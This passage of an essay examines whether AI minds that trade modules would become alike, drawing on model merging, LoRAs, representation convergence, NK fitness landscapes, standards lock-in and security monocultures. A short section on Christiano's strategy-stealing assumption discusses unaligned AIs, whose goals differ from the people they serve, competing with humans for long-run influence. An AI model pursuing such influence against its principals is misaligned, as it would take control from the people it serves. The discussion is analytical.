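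The merged model has the right value for A in the top row and for B in the middle row. In the bottom row, its value has only half of the change that A needs and has moved in the wrong direction for B. Researchers call this interference, and it tends to get worse as more tasks require changes to the same weights. In Ilharco and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, models merged from two specialised models kept about 99 per cent of the specialised models' accuracy on average, but merging all eight kept about 91 per cent.

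A LoRA, the kind of add-on that Stable Diffusion users exchange, stores such a change in compressed form. It consists of two narrow tables of numbers whose product is the change to one large table of weights. If the large table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, a full set of changes contains about 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA of width 8 contains 65,536, or 1/256 as many. When users combine several LoRAs, the changes can interfere in the same way.

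Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) compared six merging methods in *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models*, using four base models, twelve further-trained versions of each, and sixteen benchmarks. Simply adding the changes, as Ilharco and colleagues had done, was the only method that reliably improved performance. More elaborate methods, including some designed to reduce interference, typically made the models considerably worse. Engineers evidently do not yet understand interference well enough to prevent it in large language models.

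A merged model can also contain two pieces of knowledge without being able to combine them. Suppose one LoRA has learned that Ann's husband is Bo, and another has learned that Bo was born in Oslo. A model with both LoRAs should be able to work out where Ann's husband was born. *Pause Recycling LoRAs and Prioritize Mechanisms to Uncover Limits and Effectiveness* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with artificial two-step questions and mathematical word problems. Models that reused separate LoRAs often failed to connect what each had learned, especially if the base model had seen little about the subject in its original training. An economist and a physicist who merged their knowledge might likewise fail to find links between their fields.

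All these experiments used models with a common base. If two networks start from different random weights, averaging them usually produces a model that barely works, even if both have learned the same task. One reason is that the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary, and even a layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders. In one network, unit 1 might respond to edges and unit 2 to colours, while in the other network it is the other way round. Averaging them unit by unit then gives two units that detect neither edges nor colours well.

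Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) addressed this problem in *Git Re-Basin* by reordering the units of one network to match those of the other before averaging. They tested this on two image classifiers trained independently on a standard set of small pictures. After the reordering, blends of the two performed about as well as the originals. The method worked better for wide networks than for narrow ones, and they also described a case in which it fails. The method does not work for networks with different designs, because their units do not correspond one to one.

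Stitching can sometimes join networks with larger differences. An engineer takes the early layers of one network and the later layers of another, keeps their weights fixed, and trains a small connecting layer between them. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that this worked with little loss even when one network had learned from labelled pictures and the other from pictures without labels. The connecting layer does on a tiny scale what Sotala and Valpola want an exocortex to do. But half a network is a large module, so the experiment does not show that a single skill could be moved this way.

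*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of the savings from transferring something smaller than a module. The researchers learned simple maps between the internal states of smaller and larger language models, and used them to transfer a tool that picks out concepts in a model's internal activity. Training such a tool takes a lot of compute, and starting from the small model's version could halve the compute needed to train one for the large model. If a module transferred with the same saving, a mind that took it from another would still need half the compute of training its own from scratch.

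So far, modules have been easier to move between closely related minds than between unrelated ones. If this remains true, minds that share a base might become alike while large differences between families of minds survive. However, a mind could give up its own base to join a larger family, and access to that family's modules would be a good reason to do so. Hanson's process of standardisation would then apply to the minds themselves.

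### Whether networks develop a common format

Translation would take less work if minds came to represent the world in the same way without having to agree on how. In *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds*, Millidge suggested that powerful, general minds do this. He thought the translation between two networks, or even between a network and a brain, might be mostly linear, so that each number in the new format would be a weighted sum of numbers in the old one.

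Huh, Cheung and colleagues similarly proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality. To test this, they gave pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether items that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers left open whether this reflected a strong match obscured by noise or a weak match.

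Later work has made the idea more credible for models of text. In Yudkowsky's example, two AIs needed to look at the same apple before they could start matching their concepts. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, trained a translator between the embeddings of different text models without any matching pairs, relying instead on the overall pattern of embeddings in each model. The translated embeddings had a similarity of up to 0.92 with the other model's own embeddings of the same text, where 1 means they point in the same direction. Models that have learned from similar text may therefore have much more of a common language than Yudkowsky expected. But the embedding of a text is closer to a message than to a module, and translating the messages a planner sends is only part of making the planner work in a new mind.

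Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that common measures of similarity, which some of the earlier evidence relies on, can rise merely because the networks are larger. When they corrected for this by comparing each result with results from randomly shuffled data, most of the apparent convergence in the overall structure of the representations disappeared. Image models and text models still tended to place the same items near each other, but not at the same distances.

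Knowing which concepts each mind treats as similar may let us match one mind's concept of a dog with another's, but it might not be enough for a planner that has to judge how much better one option is than another. If minds already represent the world in the same way before they share any modules, some of their similarity will not come from sharing.

### Keeping modules usable

A common format might not last, because minds' internal representations change as they learn. A module that fitted perfectly ten years ago may be hard to use today. Millidge compares this to old websites, many of which no longer work in modern browsers even if the files survive. Somebody has to keep converting old modules to the current format, and this work grows with the number of modules a civilisation stores.

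Minds in constant contact could make these conversions as they went along. But a mind that had spent a century alone might return to find that it could exchange usable modules with hardly any others.

Modules also take work to find and integrate. A good index could make the search quick. If each step halves the number of candidates, finding one module among a billion takes about 30 steps, and finding one among a trillion takes about 40. But the mind has to know what to look for, and the module may be far away. Once the mind has the module, it has to adapt it to its own problem. Millidge expects minds at the edge of an expanding civilisation to work out much more for themselves, because they could not wait for an answer from home.

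Better technology could make it easier both to take a module from elsewhere and to learn the skill from scratch. Yudkowsky stressed that cheap computing makes independent learning easier. Millidge expects cheap storage and fast connections to matter more, so that minds mostly reuse what others have already worked out.

He pictures a civilisation's knowledge as a growing sphere, with solved problems inside and new ones at the surface. If the radius doubles, the surface becomes four times as large and the volume eight times. Solved problems would then make up a growing share of the problems a mind is likely to face. He admits that this is only a metaphor, and it leaves out that old solutions may stop being useful. But if it is roughly right, minds will have more and more to gain from other minds' modules, even if each module needs some adapting.

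### The success of large general systems

Millidge once expected AI to develop into many small, specialised models. He had partly changed his mind by 2023, when he wrote in *BCIs and the ecosystem of modular minds* that many tasks require the common sense of a large base model. He therefore expected people to make many customised versions of such models. He still thought small models would win at very narrow tasks, perhaps with a large model to fall back on when they failed. In 2026, he conceded that his case for specialisation had proved wrong in recent years, because large general systems had become more dominant as they became more intelligent.

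Yudkowsky had offered a possible explanation in 2008, comparing the mind to an economy in which many production lines contribute to each product. An economy that can make toasters can also make dishwashers and light bulbs, because they depend on many of the same industries. Similarly, he did not think an AI could do biology research at a human level without abilities that would let it learn many other jobs. By this analogy, a biology module would be unlikely to work without the rest of the mind.

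Salatiello nevertheless argues for specialised modules. He appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best for every possible problem. But the theorem gives equal weight to all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. The problems people want to solve have much in common, so one general system might do well at most of them. His point about efficiency is stronger. Current systems need far more data and energy than a human brain, and a modular design might need less of both even if it were no more capable.

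The success of general systems doesn't show that they have no modules inside. Many large language models are "mixtures of experts". They contain many small networks, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Salatiello describes modular models with the formula

f(x) = g(r(x))

where x is the input, r selects the modules that will work on it, and g combines their results. The selecting part is a very simple kind of controller. But developers normally train the router and the experts together, so an expert need not have a job that anyone could name, and there is little reason to think that it would work in another company's model.

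Millidge's concession therefore makes it less likely that future minds will consist of independent specialists, but it leaves open whether they will have separable parts. If they don't, the trade in modules that Bostrom imagined will never start. Minds could still become alike, because people could copy the best ones whole, as employers do in Hanson's economy of ems.

If minds turn out to be customised versions of a few base models, as Millidge predicted in 2023, there will be modules to trade, but they may be a small part of each mind. If two models share the table of 16.8 million weights described above and have different LoRAs of width 8, more than 99 per cent of the numbers each one stores are the same before they exchange anything. They could still behave differently, since a small add-on can completely change the style in which an image generator draws. But any variety among such minds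 would depend on the add-ons, which are also the easiest parts to copy.

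## Whether each function has one best module

Minds that can copy each other's modules will become alike only if they want the same ones. The argument's third premise, that each function has one best module, implies that they will want the same ones. But the premise fails if a module's value depends on the other modules in the same mind.

### Modules that depend on each other

Suppose a mind consists of a planner and a memory, and each comes in two versions. Planner A works everything out in advance and needs a memory that stores a lot of detail. Planner B improvises and needs a memory that retrieves information immediately.

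| Planner | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 |
| A | B | 4 |
| B | A | 4 |
| B | B | 9 |

A mind with both B modules may notice that the highest-scoring minds use planner A. If it copies only the planner, its score drops from 9 to 4. A mind with both A modules would lose even more by taking one B module. The best planner therefore depends on the memory it works with. If minds trade one module at a time and refuse trades that make them worse, both kinds of mind survive.

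But a mind that replaces both B modules at once raises its score from 9 to 10. Interaction between modules therefore preserves variety only if minds replace modules one at a time. Even then, it doesn't protect B minds from competition with A minds, which score higher.

Genes can interact in the same way. *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* describes pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but beneficial together, and how a population's history can determine which combination of genes it gets stuck with. Likewise, a mind that starts with planner A and memory B can improve by replacing either module, and the one it replaces first determines whether it becomes an A mind or a B mind.

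### The NK model

Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used a more general model to study how antibodies improve during an immune response. A system has N parts, and the value of each part depends on its own version and on the versions of K other parts. For every combination of those versions, the model gives the part a random value between 0 and 1. The system's score is the average value of its parts:

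W = (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N) / N

A peak is a system that no change to a single part would improve. If K = 0, the parts don't affect each other, so the same version of a part is better in every system. There is only one peak, and a system that keeps replacing worse versions with better ones will reach it. If each part has two versions, a randomly assembled system of ten parts needs five replacements on average. The third premise assumes that minds are like systems with K = 0.

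At the other extreme, K = N − 1, and every part depends on all the others. Changing one part then gives every part a new random value, so the old score doesn't help predict the new one. A mind with ten parts has ten neighbours that differ from it in one part, and its chance of scoring higher than all ten is 1 in 11. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible minds, so the expected number of peaks is 1,024 / 11, or about 93. The general formula is 2^N / (N + 1).

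Kauffman and Weinberger give an example with three parts and two peaks, which score 0.83 and 0.70 and differ in two of the parts. A system on the lower peak could reach the higher one by changing both of those parts, but changing only one of them would reduce its score to 0.63 or 0.40.

They also counted the peaks in simulated systems of 16 parts, which have 65,536 possible combinations:

| K | Average number of peaks found |
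|---|---|
| 2 | 26 |
| 4 | 184 |
| 8 | 1,109 |
| 15 | 4,370 |

The last number is higher than the 3,855 that the formula predicts, and they could not explain why.

Even very little interaction between parts can produce many peaks. In 1,000 simulations with 96 parts and K = 1, Durrett and Limic (2003), in *Rigorous Results for the NK Model*, found between 128 and about 32 million peaks per simulation. They also showed that some parts have a version that is better whatever their neighbours are, and that every peak has that version. In a mind like this, the third premise would be true of some functions and false of others. Minds would come to share modules for the functions where it is true and could continue to differ in the rest.

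The peaks may also resemble each other. One simulation with 256 parts and K = 1 had about 70 trillion peaks. A typical peak differed from the best one in 40 to 75 parts, while two random systems would differ in 128 on average. Minds stuck on different peaks like these would therefore still share most of their modules.

Evidence from real genetic systems is mixed. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports how strongly variants of short stretches of bacterial DNA regulate genes. In all three cases, the peaks were about as far apart as random variants, not clustered as in Durrett and Limic's simulation. In another bacterial system, described in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, some high peaks could be reached by steady improvement from only one of 15,673 variants, while others could be reached from up to 52.5 per cent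 of them. If minds were like this second system, a large share of them might end up on the same peak even though many others existed.

Nobody knows what K would be for a mind made of modules. Kauffman and Weinberger assigned values at random because they didn't know how the parts of an antibody interact, but engineers would try to make modules that work well with many others. They would have good reason to, because minds with weakly interacting parts might be easier to improve and might outcompete the rest. In simulations with 96 parts, systems that improved one part at a time reached an average score of 0.71 at K = 2, but only 0.58 when every part depended on all the others.

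Weak interaction also makes modules easy to trade, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems. A mind whose modules can easily move to other minds is therefore more likely to have one best module for each function. Strong interaction between modules makes variety safer, but it also reduces the trade that would threaten variety.

### Copying several modules at once

Suppose ten modules form five pairs, each like the planner and memory above. If minds swap single modules and refuse any swap that makes them worse, 32 (2⁵) kinds of mind can survive. If they swap whole pairs, every mind can have the best version of every pair, and only one kind is left. In effect, each pair has become a larger module, and the third premise is true of the pairs. If every module interacts with every other, the only safe option is to copy the entire mind, as employers do in Hanson's economy of ems.

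Minds might not know which modules work best together. Ten modules can form 45 pairs, and some modules may work best in groups of three or more. But a mind can sometimes escape from a peak without knowing this.

Csaszar and Siggelkow (2010), in *How Much to Copy?*, simulated five firms with twelve business practices each. A firm improved one practice at a time until it got stuck, then copied some randomly chosen practices from the best performer and began improving again. When practices interacted only a little, firms that copied many of them did better in the short run. In the long run, copying just one or two each time brought a large gain, because it moved the firm away from the combination where it was stuck and let it search for a better one.

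Campbell, Izquierdo and Goldstone (2022), in *Partial copying and the role of diversity in social learning performance*, studied how variety changes in such a process. They simulated 100 agents working on the same problem, each with a solution made of 15 parts. At each step, an agent looked at another agent's solution. If that solution was better, the agent copied all of it in one version of the experiment, and copied each part with a probability of 50 per cent in another. Otherwise, the agent changed one part of its own solution at random and kept the change if it helped.

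At K = 0, every group reached the best possible solution, so all its members became the same. At K = 6, agents that copied whole solutions quickly became alike and tended to settle on a solution far from the best. Agents that copied about half of a better solution produced new combinations, which kept the group varied for longer and led to better results. But as these agents became more alike, copying produced fewer new combinations, and the groups gradually converged on the best solution they had found.

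Campbell and colleagues' partial copiers kept what they copied even when it made their solutions worse. A B mind that did the same could take planner A, fall from 9 to 4, and then reach 10 by taking memory A. Interaction therefore protects variety only while minds cannot tolerate a temporary loss. A software mind might avoid even that loss, since it could try new combinations on a copy of itself and adopt one only after it worked.

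### Differences too small to matter

Even if one module is best, others may be almost as good. Suppose a planner has a setting for how far ahead it looks, and its performance falls as the setting moves away from the best value:

loss = ½λx²

Here x is the distance from the best value, and λ is the curvature, which determines how quickly the loss grows. A mind with slack ε can survive a loss of up to ε, so its setting can be as far as √(2ε/λ) from the best. If ε is 0.01, the setting can vary by about 0.14 in either direction when λ is 1, and by about 14 when λ is 0.0001.

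Slack has to shrink a great deal before this freedom disappears. Reducing slack a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, makes the range only ten times narrower, from 14 to 1.4. Likewise, in Millidge's selection formula, selection has to become a hundred times stronger to make the spread of settings ten times narrower.

In machine learning, the Rashomon set is the set of models whose performance is within a chosen margin of the best. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that when this set is large, many qualitatively different models meet the same standard of performance.

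It can be impossible to tell which of these models is best. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compares image classifiers that differ only in the random weights they started from. On one limited set of breast ultrasound images, their accuracy differed by up to 16 per cent. But models that did well on one set of images often did badly on another, so picking the top scorer was arbitrary. Minds looking for the best diagnostic module might buy different ones only because they had run different tests. If they all relied on the same public ranking, they might all buy the same module, but that choice would be just as arbitrary.

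*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the existence of many good models to noise in the world. If so, modules that predict illness or share prices should remain more varied than modules that do arithmetic. The paper also argues that a large set of good models is likely to include some simple ones. Simple modules often need less computation, so minds that want to save computation might all choose from a much smaller group.

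Millidge doubts that any difference would stay neutral under strong enough selection, because almost every feature of a mind might slightly affect its performance, if only by taking up memory or time. He finds this intuitive but says it needs more mathematical work. Bacteria offer some support, since even slightly harmful mutations are unlikely to take over in a population as large as that of *E. coli*, according to *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*.

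Selection still depends on detecting a difference between modules. Suppose one module succeeds in 90.0 per cent of cases and another in 90.1 per cent. Each would need about 720,000 independent trials for the gap to be twice its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance). A module that sorts messages might go through that many in a day, but one that decides whether to start a company might never have so many comparable cases, so its small faults could persist for a very long time.

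Some nearly neutral differences are too trivial to count as individuality. For example, the order of units in a neural network is arbitrary, so two networks can store their weights in different orders and behave identically. But two modules with the same overall performance can also behave very differently. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) therefore treats the number of near-optimal models separately from how much their predictions differ and whether they rely on different information.

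Two modules that approve or reject loans might each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. If they never make a mistake on the same case, they disagree about 100 applicants. Even if the bank has no preference between the modules, its choice determines which of those applicants get loans. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that some cases receive different predictions across many models with similar overall error.

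A mind's friends might care even more about features with no effect on its work, such as its sense of humour. Joking takes time, so strong selection might eliminate it. But if minds can spare the time to joke, competition gives them little reason to prefer one kind of joke to another, so they could still find different things funny.

### Different modules for different tasks

The best module can also differ from task to task, because speed, cost and accuracy often conflict. Suppose a quick planner costs 1 cent per decision and is right 90 per cent of the time, while a careful one costs 10 cents and is right 99 per cent of the time. The table shows the average cost of a decision, including the cost of mistakes.

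| Cost of a mistake | Quick planner | Careful planner |
|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | 6 cents | 10.5 cents |
| $1 | 11 cents | 11 cents |
| $10 | $1.01 | 20 cents |

A mind that recommends films should use the quick planner, and one that prescribes drugs should use the careful one. Speed can also determine which planner is best. If a mind has to decide within a tenth of a second, a planner that takes a minute is useless however accurate it is.

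Trade-offs like this help explain why no single animal has taken over every habitat. An animal that puts more energy into one trait has less for others, and it can't swap its fins for wings when it leaves the water. A modular mind might be able to make a similar swap. If storage is plentiful and modules load quickly, every mind can have both planners and use whichever suits the task. Many kinds of planner would still exist, but all minds could have the same collection.

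Minds would have more reason to differ if they could hold only a few modules or took a long time to load new ones. A film recommender would not give up space for a planner it rarely used. Csaszar and Siggelkow modelled a similar situation by letting the same practice have different effects in different firms, so what worked for the leader might not work for an imitator.

If each task had one best set of modules, this sort of specialisation would produce at most one kind of mind for each task. Two minds that both prescribed drugs would have no more reason to differ than they would without it.

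### Settling on one standard by chance

Minds could also become alike even if no module is best for everyone. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, explains that a gauge, the distance between a track's rails, is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it. The same is true of an interface between modules.

The economist W. Brian Arthur studied this kind of competition in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), which considers people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the process works for two types of mind, R and S, and two standards, A and B.

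| Type of mind | Value of standard A | Value of standard B |
|---|---|---|
| R | 10 + 0.1 × number of A users | 8 + 0.1 × number of B users |
| S | 7 + 0.1 × number of A users | 10 + 0.1 × number of B users |

New minds arrive one at a time, each equally likely to be R or S, and each chooses a standard and keeps it. At first, R minds choose A and S minds choose B, so which standard is ahead depends on how many of each type happen to have arrived. If B gets 21 users ahead, its lead is worth 2.1 points to a newcomer, which is more than the 2 points by which R minds would otherwise prefer A. From then on, every newcomer chooses B. If A gets 31 users ahead, every newcomer chooses A.

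If minds keep arriving, one of these leads is certain to occur, after 651 arrivals on average. B is the better standard for this population, because the average mind would get half a point more if everyone used B than if everyone used A. But A wins with probability 21/52, or about 40 per cent.

An early version of Arthur's work, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), lists four possible features of such markets: the result is inefficient, it is hard to change afterwards, it can't be predicted from supply and demand alone, and small events do not always average out. In the example, a subsidy of just over 2 points for B would at first persuade every newcomer to choose it. Once A was 1,000 users ahead, the subsidy would have to be more than 102 points. Bostrom's tax on outsourcing might have the same problem if it came late, because outsourced modules would probably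 improve as more uploads used them.

Lock-in makes the argument's conclusion depend less on its third premise. Even if different planners suit different minds, there might be little variety, because the benefit of using the same planner as everyone else might outweigh the better fit. The outcome would also depend more on chance than in Millidge's case of extreme selection. An outsider could predict that almost all newcomers would end up with one standard, but not which one. If a hundred isolated settlements went through the process in the example, about 40 would end up with A and 60 with B, so planners would vary between settlements but very little within each.

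The better minds can translate between standards, the weaker the pressure to conform. If minds could use modules made for either standard equally well, the number of users of each would no longer matter, and R and S minds could keep their own preferences. Even imperfect translation could make a large difference. Suppose it reduced the advantage of an extra user of one's own standard over an extra user of the other from 0.1 to 0.001. B would then need a lead of 2,001 users to win, and A a lead of 3,001. It would take about six million arrivals, on average, for either to get that far ahead. After the first million, some newcomers would very probably still be choosing A and others B.

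## Whether rare modules gain value as others spread

A common standard becomes more valuable as more minds adopt it, but some modules become less valuable as they spread. For example, some trading strategies make money only while few traders follow them. For modules like this, the best choice depends on what other minds use, contrary to the third premise.

Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, meaning that a type's success depends on how common it and its rivals are. Millidge thinks it is an important reason why evolution has not produced a single organism that outcompetes all others. Some niches exist because of climate or geography, but living things also create niches for one another. When a predator becomes very good at catching one kind of prey, that prey becomes scarce and the survivors evolve defences, which makes other ways of living more rewarding.

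### A mix that survives strong selection

Suppose minds choose between two trading modules. Module A looks for bargains in one large market, and module B looks in many small ones. If p is the share of minds that use A, their payoffs are

payoff of A = 3 − 2p

payoff of B = 1 + p

A earns less as more minds crowd into the large market. B earns more, because it has fewer competitors in the small ones.

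| Share of minds using A | Payoff of A | Payoff of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 67% | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 100% | 1 | 2 |

The payoffs are equal when 3 − 2p = 1 + p, which gives p = 2/3. Below that share A pays better and spreads, and above it B does. If minds adjust gradually, a standard way to describe the change is

dp/dt = βp(1 − p)(2 − 3p)

The left side is the rate of change of A's share, β is the selection pressure, and 2 − 3p is A's payoff minus B's. As long as some minds use each module at the start, A's share settles at two-thirds for any positive β. A small deviation from two-thirds halves in about 1.04/β units of time, so selection a hundred times stronger restores the mix a hundred times faster. Strong selection removed the weaker policies under the fixed scores in Millidge's formula, but here it keeps both modules because their payoffs are equal when A's share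 is two-thirds.

The mix is less stable if minds adjust abruptly. Suppose half of them use A, and then every mind switches simultaneously to the module that is currently more valuable. They all choose A, which is now worth 1 while B would be worth 2, so they all switch to B. With everyone using B, A would be worth 3, so they all switch back. After the first switch, all the minds use the same module at any given moment, but that module keeps changing.

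Other payoffs can produce cycles even when change is gradual. Imagine one module that makes deals quickly without checking them, another that cheats anyone who doesn't check, and a third that checks everything. Cheats do well among quick dealers, checkers do well among cheats, and quick dealers do well among checkers because they save the time and effort of checking. Each module may become common in turn. If the swings are wide, a module may become so rare that the last mind using it gives it up. In nature that would be extinction, but a software module could return if somebody had kept a copy.

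Even a stable mix of modules may leave each mind much like many others. In a population of a billion, about 667 million minds would use module A. Many more modules would have to coexist before it became hard to find another mind with the same ones.

The same balance can exist among identical minds if every mind has both modules and uses A for two-thirds of its trades. The large market would be just as crowded as before, and no mind would gain by changing. Frequency-dependent selection therefore preserves variety in what minds do but, as with the quick and careful planners, it preserves different kinds of mind only if having both modules puts a mind at a disadvantage.

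### Intelligence as an advantage everywhere

Crowding does not keep B in use if A is good enough. Suppose a bonus g raises A's payoff to 3 − 2p + g. The balance moves to p = (2 + g)/3. With a bonus of 0.5, A's share rises from 67 to 83 per cent. With a bonus above 1, A's payoff is higher than B's even when every other mind uses A, and B disappears.

Millidge thinks general intelligence might be an advantage of this kind. If a more intelligent mind always does better than a less intelligent one, regardless of their other traits and their rivals, frequency dependence no longer protects variety. His example is humans, who cannot outrun a tiger or outswim a dolphin but can build cars and submarines. They didn't need to be the best specialist in each habitat, because they could invent substitutes for the specialists' abilities.

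The example shows that a general ability can beat many specialised bodies, but it is weaker evidence about competition among minds that can all acquire the same ability. If the bonus comes from a separable module that works equally well alongside A and B, minds of both kinds can install it. Both payoffs then rise by g, and the balance returns to two-thirds. Easy sharing would help intelligence spread, but would also keep it from giving one kind of mind a lasting advantage. A can take over only if B minds cannot copy its bonus, or if intelligence lets A minds do B's work as well.

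#### Stealing a rival's strategy

The idea that one competitor can do whatever another does has a precedent in game theory. In some symmetrical games, an extra move never hurts a player. If the second player had a strategy that was certain to win, the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have such a strategy.

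Paul Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, applied the name to competition between humans and unaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those of the people they are supposed to serve. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them similar influence. The influence must be flexible, meaning they can later use it for whatever they want. Christiano explained in a comment that he was assuming this for the sake of argument and did not claim that it is always true.

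Under this assumption, a group that begins with half the world's resources can expect about half the influence in the long run. Its members may have to copy their rivals' methods, but they can keep their own goals. Competition could then lead minds to plan and trade in similar ways even though they still want different things.

Millidge assumes a stronger version, in which a more intelligent mind can use every strategy available to a less intelligent one, plus others. The more intelligent mind would then do at least as well in every niche, and equal resources would no longer protect its rivals.

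In a comment on Christiano's post, Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to copy a complex or subtle strategy because they don't understand it. Modular minds might avoid this problem because they can run a copied planner without knowing why its plans work, though they would still have to trust it.

#### Limits on what intelligence can replace

Millidge gives several reasons to doubt his stronger version. One is that intelligence has to be almost free. Otherwise, a mind will reach a point where more intelligence costs more than it brings in. Suppose x units of computing let a mind earn 20√x, and each unit costs 2:

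profit = 20√x − 2x

Profit is highest at 25 units of computing, where the mind earns 100 and pays 50. With 100 units it earns 200 and pays 200, so the more intelligent mind has nothing left to live on. In a simpler job, where a mind earns 8√x from x units, profit is highest at only 4 units. Minds of different intelligence could coexist because their jobs reward intelligence differently. Cheaper computing would raise both amounts without making them equal. If the price halved, they would become 100 and 16 units.

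Position can matter more than ability. A person might be more intelligent than the president of the United States and able to give the same orders, but officials would follow only the president's. Copying the steps that led to the presidency might not work either, because conditions will have changed by the next election. Those who already have power or resources may therefore keep them for a long time against more intelligent rivals. However, minds in different positions do not need different modules, since two identical minds could hold different powers by running different countries.

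A generally more intelligent mind may also lack some specialised skill. Millidge points out that someone with an IQ of 145 is not necessarily better at every intellectual task than someone with an IQ of 130. He finds this less reassuring for AI, because current AI systems seem able to learn a wider range of things than a human brain. An advanced AI might create a specialist whenever it needed one.

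Millidge also thinks that if there are enough different minds at the beginning, the weaker ones might form a coalition against any mind that seems about to win. Such a coalition would preserve several independent powers, but its members might share all their best modules to compete.

### The danger of shared faults

If every mind uses the same module, they all have its faults. The security specialist Dan Geer and his co-authors made this argument about software in 2003. Most personal computers then ran Microsoft Windows, so an attack on one weakness in it could spread to a very large share of the world's machines. Geer and his co-authors called for more variety, comparing the problem to farming, where a single disease can destroy a field of identical plants.

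The benefit of variety is avoiding a complete collapse. Suppose each module has a 5 per cent chance of being disabled by someone each year, and that these events are independent. The table compares a population in which everyone uses one module with a population divided equally among ten.

| | One module | Ten modules |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of minds disabled in a year | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that at least one attack succeeds | 5% | 40% |
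| Chance that every mind is disabled | 5% | about 1 in 10 trillion |

Variety replaces rare disasters with frequent smaller ones, without reducing the average number of minds that fail. This is better if the surviving minds can repair the failed ones, because a complete collapse would leave none to make repairs.

But variety can make security worse if the minds depend on one another. Suppose an attacker who breaks into any one mind can reach a store of memories they all share. Ten different modules then give the attacker ten ways in, and the yearly chance of a breach rises from 5 to 40 per cent. Defenders also have to inspect ten modules instead of one. If concentrating on a single module let them cut its risk from 5 to 0.5 per cent, the average loss would fall to a tenth, though a total collapse would still be possible. One repair would also fix a fault in every mind.

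The calculation for ten modules also holds only if their faults are independent. Ten planners adapted from the same original may share its worst weakness. A population can therefore look varied but offer little protection. Minds that want protection may need modules with separate histories, though these are usually the hardest to fit into another mind.

Even if a varied population is safer, a single mind needs its own reason to use a less popular module. One reason may be that rare modules are safer from attack. An attack on a module with a million users can do far more damage, or earn far more, than an attack on a module with ten, so criminals will probably spend more effort on the popular module.

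Accidental failures can have a similar effect through prices. Suppose module A earns 10 a day but fails completely on one day in a hundred, so it averages 9.90. Module B never fails but normally earns only 9.90. If nearly everyone uses A, the few minds with B can charge much more when A fails. If they earn 30 on that day, their average is about 10.10. Some minds would therefore switch to B, and the extra profit would shrink as they did. This works only if minds with B can raise their prices in a crisis. If a government capped those prices at the usual level, minds with B would earn no more than minds with A and would lose that reason to be different.

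### How quick copying can end a search

Minds that copy the best available module may stop looking for a better one. Lazer and Friedman studied this risk in *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, a version of which was published in 2007. They simulated agents working on a complex problem, with less successful agents imitating more successful ones, and varied how efficiently the network spread information and how fast the information travelled. Efficient networks did better at first, but poorly connected networks did better in the long run because their members explored more possibilities before settling on one.

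The number of extra attempts can be large. If the middle mind in a row of 101 finds a fairly good planner and every mind can see every other, they can all copy it in the next round. If each mind sees only its immediate neighbours, the planner spreads by one place in each direction per round and takes 50 rounds to reach both ends. If every mind still without it makes one attempt of its own in each round, the row makes 2,450 attempts in the meantime. Many will fail, but they start from different planners, and one may lead to something much better.

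This matters most when there are many local peaks, as in the NK model with strongly interacting parts. With only one peak, slow communication just delays the climb. Poor connections also have roughly the same effect on a population as partial copying had on Campbell and colleagues' agents.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested a related idea with people. The participants were 144 students, according to Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?*. Each worked at a computer in a group of six, trying to find a cure for an imaginary virus. Everyone began with the same six ingredients and could mix them to make new ones.

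The game had two separate paths of discovery. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* reports that players could make the most powerful ingredient only by combining the final products of both paths. In a fully connected group, each member could see what all the others had made. A partially connected group was split into three pairs, and players saw only their partner's results. *Collective minds* adds that the pairs exchanged members twice during the experiment, so discoveries could spread between pairs.

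ASU News' *The pitfalls of knowing more* (2016) reports that the success rate for the most complex innovations was zero in fully connected groups and 58 per cent in partially connected ones. The 144 students would make 24 groups of six. If 12 of these were partially connected, 58 per cent probably means that seven of the 12 succeeded. The chance that all seven successful groups would then be partially connected, if the type of connection made no difference, is about 1 in 440, so the result is unlikely to be luck even though the experiment was small.

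Fully connected groups could easily commit to one path. Once a member had made something useful, the others could copy it and try to improve it, so they had little reason to start on the other path. A group split into separate pairs was more likely to follow both. Derex and Boyd found that partially connected groups produced more diverse solutions and used this diversity to develop complex solutions that no fully connected group reached.

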